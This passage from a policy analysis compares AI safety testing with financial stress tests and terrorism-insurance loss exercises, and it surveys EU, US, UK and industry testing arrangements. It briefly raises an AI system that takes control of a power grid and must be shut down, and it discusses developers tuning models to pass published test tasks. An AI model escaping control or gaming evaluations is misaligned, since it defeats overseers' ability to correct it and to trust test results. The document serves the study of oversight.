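Judge explains that supervisors could afford to be strict because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that couldn't raise enough from investors. Without that money, announcing that a bank was too weak might have caused it to collapse. Supervisors are reluctant to run a public test that may reveal bad news unless they can contain the effects. These supervisors could also base the scenario on the actual crisis, so they didn't have to guess what kind of trouble to prepare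 for.

Early European tests were much less convincing. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July 2011, and governments had to rescue it about three months later.

The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose a government institute finds that a model already in wide use can help novices attack hospitals. If nobody can withdraw the model or protect the hospitals, publishing the finding may only advertise the danger. The institute would then have a reason to keep quiet or to choose an easier test. A regulator would therefore need to arrange in advance the means to respond, such as a legal power to suspend access, or money and staff to fix weaknesses in likely targets.

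Strict testing is easier before a developer releases a model than after. A bank already has depositors who may panic, whereas a developer can delay a release, which costs it money but doesn't endanger anyone who depends on the model.

### The terrorism-insurance data call

Insurers usually estimate future losses from past claims, but large terrorist attacks are too rare for that. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme that requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing very large losses.

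The Treasury collects data from the insurers every year through a "data call", which was voluntary in 2016 and became mandatory in 2017, except for insurers with less than $10 million in relevant premiums. Since 2017, the Treasury has also asked insurers to estimate what they would have to pay under their existing policies after an imaginary attack, which is new each year (U.S. Treasury, 2026). An outside company collects the answers and gives the Treasury combined or anonymous results.

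The 2026 scenario combined a physical attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, with a cyberattack on a large cloud-computing provider. The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) specified how much damage insurers should assume at different distances from the attack, and what share of workers there would be killed or injured. It also assumed that a quarter of the cloud provider's services would return after 18 hours, another quarter after 36, another after 72 and the rest after 168, so the average service would be down for about three days.

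These instructions prevent many disagreements. Insurers do not have to decide whether the attack would succeed, whether customers would pay a ransom (the Treasury told them to leave this out), or whether certain exclusions in their policies would apply. They still have to estimate how many customers depend on the cloud provider and how many have a working backup.

The total is harder to interpret because each insurer is told to choose the cloud provider whose failure would cost it the most. Suppose one insurer would lose $10 million if provider X failed and $4 million if Y did, while another would lose $3 million from X and $9 million from Y. Their answers add up to $19 million, but the failure of either provider alone would cost the two insurers a combined $13 million. The national total may therefore be higher than the cost of any single attack that fits the scenario.

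The Treasury also asks insurers to divide their losses between themselves, their reinsurers (the private companies that insure them) and the government. An insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its relevant premiums for the previous year. If losses across the industry exceed $200 million, the government pays 80 percent of the insurer's remaining losses, up to an overall limit. An insurer with $500 million in premiums and $300 million in losses would pay the first $100 million. The government would pay $160 million of the other $200 million, leaving the insurer and its reinsurers with a total of $140 million.

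In the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), insurers' estimates of losses in the Ashburn scenario total about $14.6 billion, almost nine-tenths of it from cyber losses. The government would pay about $4.8 billion of the total and later recover more than that through surcharges on business insurance. Losses in the previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, totaled only about $1.5 billion.

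Participation is high among the insurers that most affect these totals. The Treasury estimates that the larger domestic insurers that responded in 2026 account for at least 99.7 percent of the relevant premiums in their size category. The figure for small insurers was at least 74.1 percent, but they don't have to answer the question about the attack. The Treasury reasons that their market share is too small to affect the total much, although a few might suffer serious losses.

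The Treasury has tried running a model itself for small insurers. It used their data to build a simplified portfolio based on 23 insurers, then simulated a ransomware attack on a leading email provider 10,000 times. Losses averaged $20.5 million a year, with a 5 percent chance of exceeding $51.6 million in a year and a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding $1.7 billion. This range is more useful than a single estimate to a government that has to pay for the worst years.

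Nobody has been able to check these estimates against a real attack of the kind described. The Treasury checks the premiums insurers report against their filings with state regulators, which can catch reporting errors but can't show whether the loss estimates are accurate.

### Lloyd's scenarios

Lloyd's of London, a market where many separate firms sell insurance, has used its own disaster scenarios for decades. The firms estimate their losses from the same set of events, so Lloyd's can see whether too many of them are exposed to the same disaster. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), who want to adapt the Treasury's exercise for AI, report that 57 firms took part in the Lloyd's exercise in 2023, compared with an estimate of more than 700 for the Treasury's 2017 data call.

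The Lloyd's exercises cover more kinds of disaster than the Treasury's data call, including climate risks as well as terrorism and cyberattacks. The data call covers more of the American market, and the government can require insurers to answer. Carpenter and colleagues think insurers would be unlikely to share this expertise without government pressure. Lloyd's experience suggests that a private body can also obtain it, provided that firms need its permission to do business. AI developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not need its permission to release a model.

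The number of firms is also weak evidence of the estimates' quality, because seven hundred insurers that all rely on the same few commercial risk models could make the same mistake.

### Proposals and practice

In December 2024, Microsoft began gathering experts from eight fields, including aviation, medicines and nuclear energy, to see what AI evaluators could learn from them. Judge wrote the case study on banks. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, published in 2025, draws three general lessons: evaluators should specify exactly what they are measuring and why, follow common standards for running tests, and make clear how results inform decisions.

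These lessons are sensible but fall well short of a plan for an AI stress test, because they don't specify who would write the scenario or what would happen to a model that did badly. Microsoft groups bank stress tests with cybersecurity as fields where regulators may use tests more to learn about risks than to trigger enforcement. That understates how much the US bank test depends on consequences, since a bad result usually means the bank must hold more capital. Microsoft also develops and sells AI, so it has an interest in how strict the rules are.

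Carpenter and colleagues have a more specific plan, in which the government would describe an AI catastrophe in detail each year and insurers would estimate the losses. Officials could also use the scenarios to look for weaknesses, and insurers would contribute staff and methods that war games usually lack. Repeating the exercise would build expertise in both government and the insurance industry. Carpenter and colleagues put the terrorism programme's costs at $4 million to $7 million a year, but that figure seems to leave out the insurers' work. The Treasury estimates that larger insurers spend about 90 hours completing each form.

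Another proposal is for government supervisors to work inside AI companies, as they do inside large American banks. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, proposed this in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, an article published in Arabic in September 2026. He wants developers to show that their staff could override or shut down an AI system that had taken control of a power grid or payment network. The companies would not see the scenarios beforehand. The Fed publishes its recession scenarios, although Hughes believes it keeps them secret too.

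The plans by Hughes and by Carpenter and colleagues are still proposals. Financial regulators are further along, but they plan to test banks and other financial firms, not AI developers. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyber incidents and disruption. In October 2026 the Bank was also considering a test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

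Australia's financial regulator also plans to run its first AI stress tests in 2027, covering banks, insurers and pension funds. UA.News' *Australia’s APRA to conduct AI risk stress tests* reports that the regulator is worried about attackers using AI to exploit software flaws before firms can install security updates. These tests could show how well the targets of an attack would cope, but not which developer's model had made the attack easier.

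### How far the analogy holds

A bank stress test measures whether a bank could survive a disaster, so it is closer to a test of a developer's safeguards and emergency procedures than to a dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether a model could help cause a disaster. Like a bank's capital, safeguards and emergency procedures are supposed to hold up under pressure, and a regulator could subject every developer to the same attack. Hughes's shutdown test is an example of such a test of emergency procedures.

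Even then, AI has no common unit like money. A supervisor can add a bank's losses on mortgages to its losses on shares and subtract the total from its capital. An AI regulator might measure safeguards by how many hours experts need to break them, but 100 hours to get help with hacking does not represent the same danger as 100 hours to get help with a biological weapon. The regulator could not sensibly add or average the two.

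Carpenter and colleagues would measure the harm in money instead. They argue that a cyberattack or an epidemic does the kinds of damage that insurers already estimate, whether or not the attacker used AI. This is a good argument for asking insurers about the damage, but their estimates would cover only insured losses, so the estimate could be low for an attack that killed many uninsured people.

Insurers' estimates also don't show which model is more dangerous. Suppose insurers agree that a certain cloud outage would cost $10 billion. An attacker has a 0.5 percent chance of causing it without AI, a 1 percent chance with one developer's model and a 4 percent chance with another's. The expected loss from one attempt is $50 million without AI, $100 million with the first model and $400 million with the second, so the first model adds $50 million and the second adds $350 million. Insurers can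 supply only the $10 billion figure, so evaluators would still need comparable tests to estimate the probabilities.

The lack of an accepted loss model matters most here. The Fed's models are controversial even though they draw on records of earlier recessions, and AI has no such record. Carpenter and colleagues reply that many people in 2001 also thought terrorism was uninsurable, yet a market for terrorism insurance now exists. They add that even rough estimates would be useful, because people who plan for a disaster also think of ways to prevent it.

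The terrorism example shows that a government can start such an exercise without much past data. But the government pays a large share of the losses from very large attacks, so the existence of a market doesn't prove that insurers can estimate those losses accurately. The Treasury also tells insurers that the attack succeeds and how much it destroys, which is the hardest part to work out. An AI scenario could do the same, and insurers could then estimate the cost, but the exercise would not test whether the attack was possible.

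For the same reason, it is doubtful that insurers would restrain exaggerated fears of AI, although Carpenter and colleagues expect them to. They think underwriting (judging and pricing risks) would give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. But in the Treasury's exercise, insurers estimate the cost of an event without judging its probability. A careful estimate of the damage from an impossible attack would still be misleading. The organisers could also ask insurers or other experts for probabilities, but much less evidence would support those estimates.

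Unlike recessions, attackers also adapt to defences. Suppose an attacker can choose between three routes into a hospital's network, with success rates of 30, 20 and 10 percent. If a stress test covers only the first, and the hospital cuts that route's success rate to 5 percent, the attacker will switch to the second, so the risk falls only to 20 percent. Terrorists adapt too, so it is reasonable for the Treasury to change its scenario every year. But this makes it harder to tell whether defences are improving, as the jump from $1.5 billion for Newark to $14.6 billion for Ashburn shows.

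Carpenter and colleagues consider unpredictability the greatest difficulty. An AI catastrophe could spread around the world and set off others, while the Treasury's scenarios describe one attack with specified effects. They answer that estimates for one kind of disaster can help with similar ones, and that any serious policy on advanced AI would have to adapt as the technology develops. They also argue that the only way to learn whether the method would work for AI is to try it. Given the low cost, a trial seems worthwhile, particularly for cyberattacks on cloud providers, where insurers already have relevant policies and have just answered similar questions. A trial would be less informative for a disaster large enough to bankrupt the insurers themselves.

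## Who sets common scenarios

The Federal Reserve can test every large American bank against the same hypothetical recession because the banks are required to take part. AI developers face no similar test in Europe or the United States, although several public bodies have some influence over how developers test their models. Five questions help compare these arrangements: who writes the scenario, who runs the test, who sees the result, whether developers have to comply, and whether they all face the same test.

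| Arrangement | Who writes the scenario | Who runs the test | Who sees the result | Binding? | Same test for all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the European Commission can run its own | The Commission; at most a summary for the public | The Act is, the code is voluntary | No |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | The public, in summary | Developers must follow their own frameworks | No |
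| US testing agreements | Government evaluators | Government evaluators | The government and the developer; little for the public since June 2026 | No | Not disclosed |
| US classified hacking tests | National security agencies | The government | The government; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No | Possibly, among those that take part |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | The institute | The government and the developer; the public in some cases | No | Often, for models it can get |
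| International network | Members, for joint exercises | Some of the members | The public | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Each developer | Each developer | The developer decides | No | No |

Developers mostly write their own scenarios under the laws that bind them, and they can refuse to take part when a government writes the scenario. The main exception is a power the European Commission gained in August 2026.

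### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate such models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Until a European standard specifies these protocols and tools, developers can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025.

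The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories then write scenarios for each risk. The code requires an appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail but does not specify the attacker, budget or target.

Its rules on testing are more specific. Other teams should be able to reproduce a test, the results should hold outside the test environment, and elicitation should match what realistic misusers could do. Alder, the invented developer that allowed a novice five attempts in a chat window, would struggle to defend that limit if novices can easily get better tools. But Alder could keep a novice with a free weekend as the only attacker in its scenarios unless the Commission found that choice inappropriate.

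Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it, so the AI Office can notice much more easily than an outside reader when two developers assumed different attackers.

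The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if a developer's documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the model and its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

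The Commission could use the same scenario specification every time it tests a model, which would gradually produce comparable results. However, the Act provides testing powers for investigating particular models and doesn't create a regular exercise like a bank stress test. Developers can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025. Those that decline must still obey the Act, but they can show compliance in other ways, which will probably make their tests harder to compare with signatories' tests.

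### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new advanced model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. A violation can cost up to $1 million. Alder and Birch could both comply while testing against completely different attackers. The law also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that commits to less is less likely to violate its framework.

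Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Developers have much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues see this as a way to collect evidence before choosing stricter rules, because acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

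This approach depends on someone being able to do the verifying, and the Carnegie report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The report also treats the level of detail required in developers' frameworks as something California has yet to decide. If the state required every framework to give the attacker's education, budget and time, readers could compare the scenarios even if the state wrote none of them.

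California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. If the three states agreed on one template for describing a scenario, developers would have little reason to write a different description for the rest of the country.

Some people who worked on the Carnegie report have since taken jobs at organisations that SB 53 affects. One writer now works at Anthropic, and an advisory group member works at OpenAI. Another writer works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of serious AI incidents under the law.

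### The US testing centre

The federal government's main testing centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to its official NIST page. It remains the main contact for companies that want to work with the government on testing. It also leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, particularly from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

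In May 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, and specialists from other agencies can take part. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements, so five companies were participating, but Meta was not.

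The announcement does not identify any test, scenario or threshold, and the centre's work has since become less public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Department of Commerce removed details of the agreements from its website in May, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

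There have been at least two exceptions. NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and in July the UK institute published an assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which it had carried out jointly with the centre. The joint assessment included the most capable American models but did not name them. Someone choosing between an American and a Chinese model could therefore read the centre's assessment of the Chinese model but might find nothing similar for the American one.

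The centre also has little power to act on what it finds. Transformer points out that neither AI companies nor other parts of the government are legally obliged to listen to it. It had apparently tested Anthropic's models a few days before the government restricted their export, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. The Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reports that the centre was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or suppressed findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

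### The classified hacking tests

A separate federal programme covers only models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring this ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials.

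Developers can choose to submit a model for this decision. If the model is covered, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval process.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it. The public therefore does not know most of the twelve fields of a scenario specification, including the target, the defences and the number of attempts.

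If the agencies use the same tests and threshold for every model, this programme could become the closest American equivalent of a common stress test. Its designers can draw on secret knowledge of how states attack networks, which most developers lack. But outsiders could not tell whether the threshold had changed between developers' models.

Mingyan Liu's related objection, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Liu also criticises the lack of public criteria for trusted partners, who get early access to the most capable models.

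### Britain and the international network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to being a common tester in practice, because it runs models from several developers on the same cyber ranges and publishes some of the results. It has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart according to Transformer, and about eight times according to the Associated Press. AISI said in 2024 that it concentrates on testing models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it can leave out a slightly weaker model with much weaker safeguards.

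AISI also depends on access that others can take away. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. That month, AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. On 12 October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He warned that countries relying on other people's technology should be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

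Britain plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the changes include identifying, reporting and reviewing serious incidents and near misses. The changes it describes don't include a duty to give AISI models for testing, so AISI's access would remain voluntary.

On the day of Narayan's speech, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. AISI plans to develop these practices with industry and others. It has no direct regulatory powers, so it cannot force developers to adopt them. But a regulator may later find it easier to make a practice compulsory if developers helped to write it.

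The international network's guidance of July 2026 has the narrower purpose of helping outside evaluators choose an objective, select benchmarks, draw out a model's abilities, and keep logs that help them find mistakes. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry's page on the guidance, says the guidance covers tests that score each answer without direct human judgement. A trial in which volunteers work in a laboratory is therefore outside its scope.

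Some members' advice would also lead evaluators to choose different tests. As UK AISI summarises it, the French institute recommends deciding first which decision a test should inform, then starting with quick tests to see whether there is anything to investigate. The Singaporean institute discusses how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions instead of the model alone. Both suggestions are useful to an evaluator with one client and one product, but two evaluators who follow them for different clients will probably produce results that can't be compared.

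### The developers' own body

The Frontier Model Forum could in principle write common scenarios, since its members know their models and have the staff to run the tests. So far, it has mostly described what developers do, and it presents its guide to capability assessments as a snapshot of emerging practice. In its report on outside assessments, the Forum says the right mix depends on factors such as how close a model is to a threshold, how the developer will deploy it, and the developer's expertise. Two members could follow this advice and commission quite different tests.

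Companies have a mixed record on earlier voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies. Publishing a policy is much easier than accepting a scenario that a competitor helped to write, so a voluntary common test would probably attract fewer companies, and might not attract the ones that most need testing.

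### Proposals for a common tester

Liu would add outside assessors to the classified programme. The Department of Defense would designate some of its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests, and government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. They also don't depend on money from AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work.

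This would make undetected errors less likely at a modest cost. However, a centre that depends on Department of Defense funding may be reluctant to contradict the NSA, which is part of the same department. The public would still not see the scenario or the score, but the assessors could publish a short statement on whether every developer faced the same test conditions.

Another proposal from 2026 would create an industry self-regulator under government supervision. American stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). This private body writes and enforces rules for its member firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and brokers that deal with the public generally have to join.

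A self-regulator for AI could charge its members enough to hire specialists, and could revise a scenario faster than a legislature. But its members would prefer scenarios in which the attacker gets little help from their models. The government could limit this problem by setting the attacker's resources and the scale of harm, and leaving the self-regulator to design the tasks and run the tests. Membership would also have to be compulsory, or a developer could leave after a bad result.

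Federal teams could instead run tests that developers have not seen. Every developer would then face the same test, and none could train its model for the specific tasks. NIST already has a programme for testing models on unseen data. But the programme will begin with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, and interpreting images is quite different from simulating a cyberattack.

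Staffing would be a bigger obstacle than computing costs. The American centre receives $10 million a year. If a specialist costs $250,000, including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computers or laboratories. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The teams would also need a legal right to test each model, because a developer that expects a bad result can withdraw from a voluntary agreement.

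Anthropic has proposed a regime modelled on aviation. In the United States, manufacturers do much of the testing of a new airliner against standards set by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and airlines cannot carry passengers in it until the FAA has certified the design. A separate agency investigates accidents, so the FAA does not investigate its own mistakes. A similar system for AI would attach consequences to the results of a common test, but it would require compulsory approval, which Executive Order 14409 avoids.

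Aviation also shows how a regulator can come to depend on the companies it oversees. The FAA authorises some manufacturers' employees to check compliance on its behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators criticised this arrangement as a weakness in the FAA's oversight. An AI regulator with 40 specialists would find it very hard to avoid delegating in the same way. It would also know much less about how AI systems fail than the FAA knows about how aircraft fail.

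### The case for one test

Without a common test, differences between tests can hide differences between models. Suppose each developer's choice of test adds a random error to its score with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about the same as in the invented example of five laboratories. The error in the difference between two developers' scores then has a standard deviation of

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points

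If one model's true success rate is 10 percentage points higher than the other's and the errors follow a normal distribution, the more dangerous model will get the lower score about 24 percent of the time. A common test removes this error if the test affects both models equally.

A common test also makes it harder for a developer to choose an easy scenario, and it saves small companies the cost of designing their own. Regulators can use it to follow progress over time, and other laboratories need to learn only one set-up to check results.

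But an error that affects every model equally cancels out only when models are compared with each other, not when they are measured against a fixed threshold. Suppose the common test allows too little time, so every score is 20 points too low. Two models with true success rates of 65 and 55 percent would score 45 and 35. Their ranking would be correct, but both would wrongly fall below a 50 percent threshold. If developers had used different tests, one might have allowed more time and discovered the problem.

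### The case for varied tests

The science behind these tests is at an early stage, so fixing a standard now is risky. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls the measurement of AI safety relatively immature. The Forum's members benefit from delays to binding standards, but NIST has no such interest and reached much the same conclusion.

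A good test can quickly lose its value. By July 2026, the two leading models were finishing AISI's range "The Last Ones" in most of their runs. If a law had adopted that range in April as the standard for dangerous ability, it would soon have needed a harder test.

Companies also tend to concentrate on whatever a standard measures. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers, began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Manufacturers then improved their cars. In 2016, the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one earned a good rating.

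AI developers could respond in the same way without intending to deceive anyone. If the common biological test used one harmless virus as its proxy, a developer might train its safeguards mostly on questions about similar viruses. Its model would then look safer on the test than it would be against an attacker interested in bacteria.

Varied tests are also more likely to find an unexpected weakness. Suppose five developers can each run four tests, and their models share a hidden dangerous ability. Each distinct test has an independent 10 percent chance of revealing it, and the developers tell one another what they find. The chance that at least one of *n* distinct tests reveals the ability is 1 − 0.9^*n*.

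| Common tests per developer | Own tests per developer | Distinct tests in total | Chance of finding the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 88% |
| 1 | 3 | 16 | 81% |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 72% |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 57% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 34% |

The first common test reduces the chance of finding the ability by about 6 percentage points, and the fourth reduces it by about 23. Including one common test therefore makes at least one comparison possible with a small loss in the chance of finding the ability, but using only common tests gives up most of the benefit of variety.

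The table probably overstates that benefit, because evaluators with similar training tend to overlook the same things. The benefit also depends on developers sharing what they find. If they keep their results secret, each has only its own four tests and a 34 percent chance of finding the ability, the same as if all the tests were common. Requiring developers to report dangerous findings to one another, or to a government institute, could therefore matter more than how varied the tests are.

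### What to standardise first

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, offers a way to decide what a standard should cover. It distinguishes three kinds of problem: those on which experts lack a scientific or technical consensus, those where established risk-management methods fit AI badly, and those where organisations fail to follow agreed practice. A standard helps most with the third kind, because it gives developers a reason to do what experts already recommend. A regulator that standardised an answer experts still dispute could make a mistake harder to correct.

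Rules for reporting the attacker's budget, the number of runs and how cheating was handled could come first, because few experts would dispute them. It is much less settled whether proxy tasks are valid, so a law that made written protocols the only biological test could mislead every regulator that relied on it.

How severe a scenario should be is only partly a technical question. Experts can say what an attacker with $10,000 can do, but whether developers must guard against that attacker is a political choice. A government could make this choice before the measurement science is mature, as nuclear regulators do when they define a design-basis threat. Evaluators could then try different proxy tasks for the same attacker.

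The European Commission could try this without a new law. It could publish one reference scenario and invite developers to include it, alongside their own scenarios, in the reports they already send to the AI Office. Developers could refuse, since the code leaves the choice of scenarios to them. But the Commission could still use the reference scenario whenever it tested a model, and a developer whose report was much more reassuring than the Commission's results would have to explain the difference.

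## Keeping common tests secret, current and comparable over time

If the European Commission published a reference scenario, outsiders could check whether its attacker was realistic and its scoring fair. But developers could train their models to refuse the published tasks, and those models might still help with similar tasks. Secret tasks are harder to prepare for, but outsiders have to trust whoever wrote and scored them. American financial regulators have struggled with the same choice since the 1990s.

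### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee American mortgages, and by mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them. A 1992 law created a regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to test whether they had enough capital to survive ten bad years. The law required the test to be public and specific enough for anyone with the right data to run it. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box". OFHEO therefore published every equation and parameter.

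Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control of them, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90 percent of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, they were about 16 times as likely. Defaults during the crisis were four to five times what the old model predicted, even when the researchers gave it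 the actual house prices and interest rates.

The scenario was also too mild. It assumed house prices would fall by 11 percent, while the real fall was about 18 percent. It had prices rising slightly for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages become more likely to default.

The table shows when estimated losses on these mortgages would first have exceeded the legal minimum capital for them.

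| Default model | With OFHEO's house prices | With the fall that really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with added data such as local unemployment | Second quarter of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

The original test gave no useful warning before the companies failed in the third quarter of 2008. Nobody in 2006 could have known how far prices would fall, so the right-hand column relies on hindsight. But OFHEO could have re-estimated its model at any time, which would have produced the warning three quarters earlier.

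Even the improved versions reacted late, because the test covered only mortgages the companies already held. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. A test of an AI model has a similar weakness if it covers only the tools available on the day of release.

Frame and colleagues think full disclosure helps explain why OFHEO did not change the model. Every change required public notice, review by other agencies and republication, and could provoke the companies. Disclosure also gave the companies less reason to improve their own risk management, and let them take risks that the model captured badly.

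However, disclosure was only one of OFHEO's problems. It depended on Congress for its annual budget, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. The law also fixed parts of the scenario. A stronger regulator might have kept a public model up to date. Publication at least let Frame and colleagues work out what had gone wrong.

OFHEO could also have published a procedure for updating the model instead of a fixed set of numbers. Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model each quarter using only the most recent seven years of data, which cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. A rule requiring this would have been as open as the original, and OFHEO would not have needed a new rule each time the numbers changed.

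### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's models

The Federal Reserve used to keep many details of its models private, though it published its recession scenarios. Several business groups sued, claiming that this secrecy violated the law on how agencies make rules (Mondaq, *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*). The Federal Reserve (2025) then proposed to disclose its models and invite comments on them. Under the final rules of September 2026, the public can comment every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models.

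Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, expects public comments to make the stress test models more effective and fair, and the Fed more accountable, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that banking groups argue openness improves accuracy and helps banks plan. Their argument about planning is reasonable, since a bank that doesn't know how the Fed calculates its losses can only guess how much capital it will need.

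Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, has compared full transparency to "handing out ... the test in advance", according to *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) expects banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. They could also buy temporary protection that would be unrealistic to maintain in a real crisis. If many banks favour the same assets, the test could create a new risk to the financial system. He adds that the Fed cannot take back the details after publishing them.

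Barr also warns that comments could push capital requirements in only one direction. Suppose a model overestimates a bank's mortgage losses by $10 billion and underestimates its trading losses by the same amount, so the total is right. The bank complains only about the mortgage estimate. If the Fed corrects only that estimate, the total becomes $10 billion too low, although the bank's complaint was accurate. AI developers commenting on a common test would have the same incentive. A regulator could partly correct for this by paying independent experts to look for errors that make the test too easy.

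Some of Barr's objections are to the new models themselves and would apply even if the Fed had kept them secret. He estimates that three of the new models would have raised banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed says the final changes should not materially affect total capital requirements.

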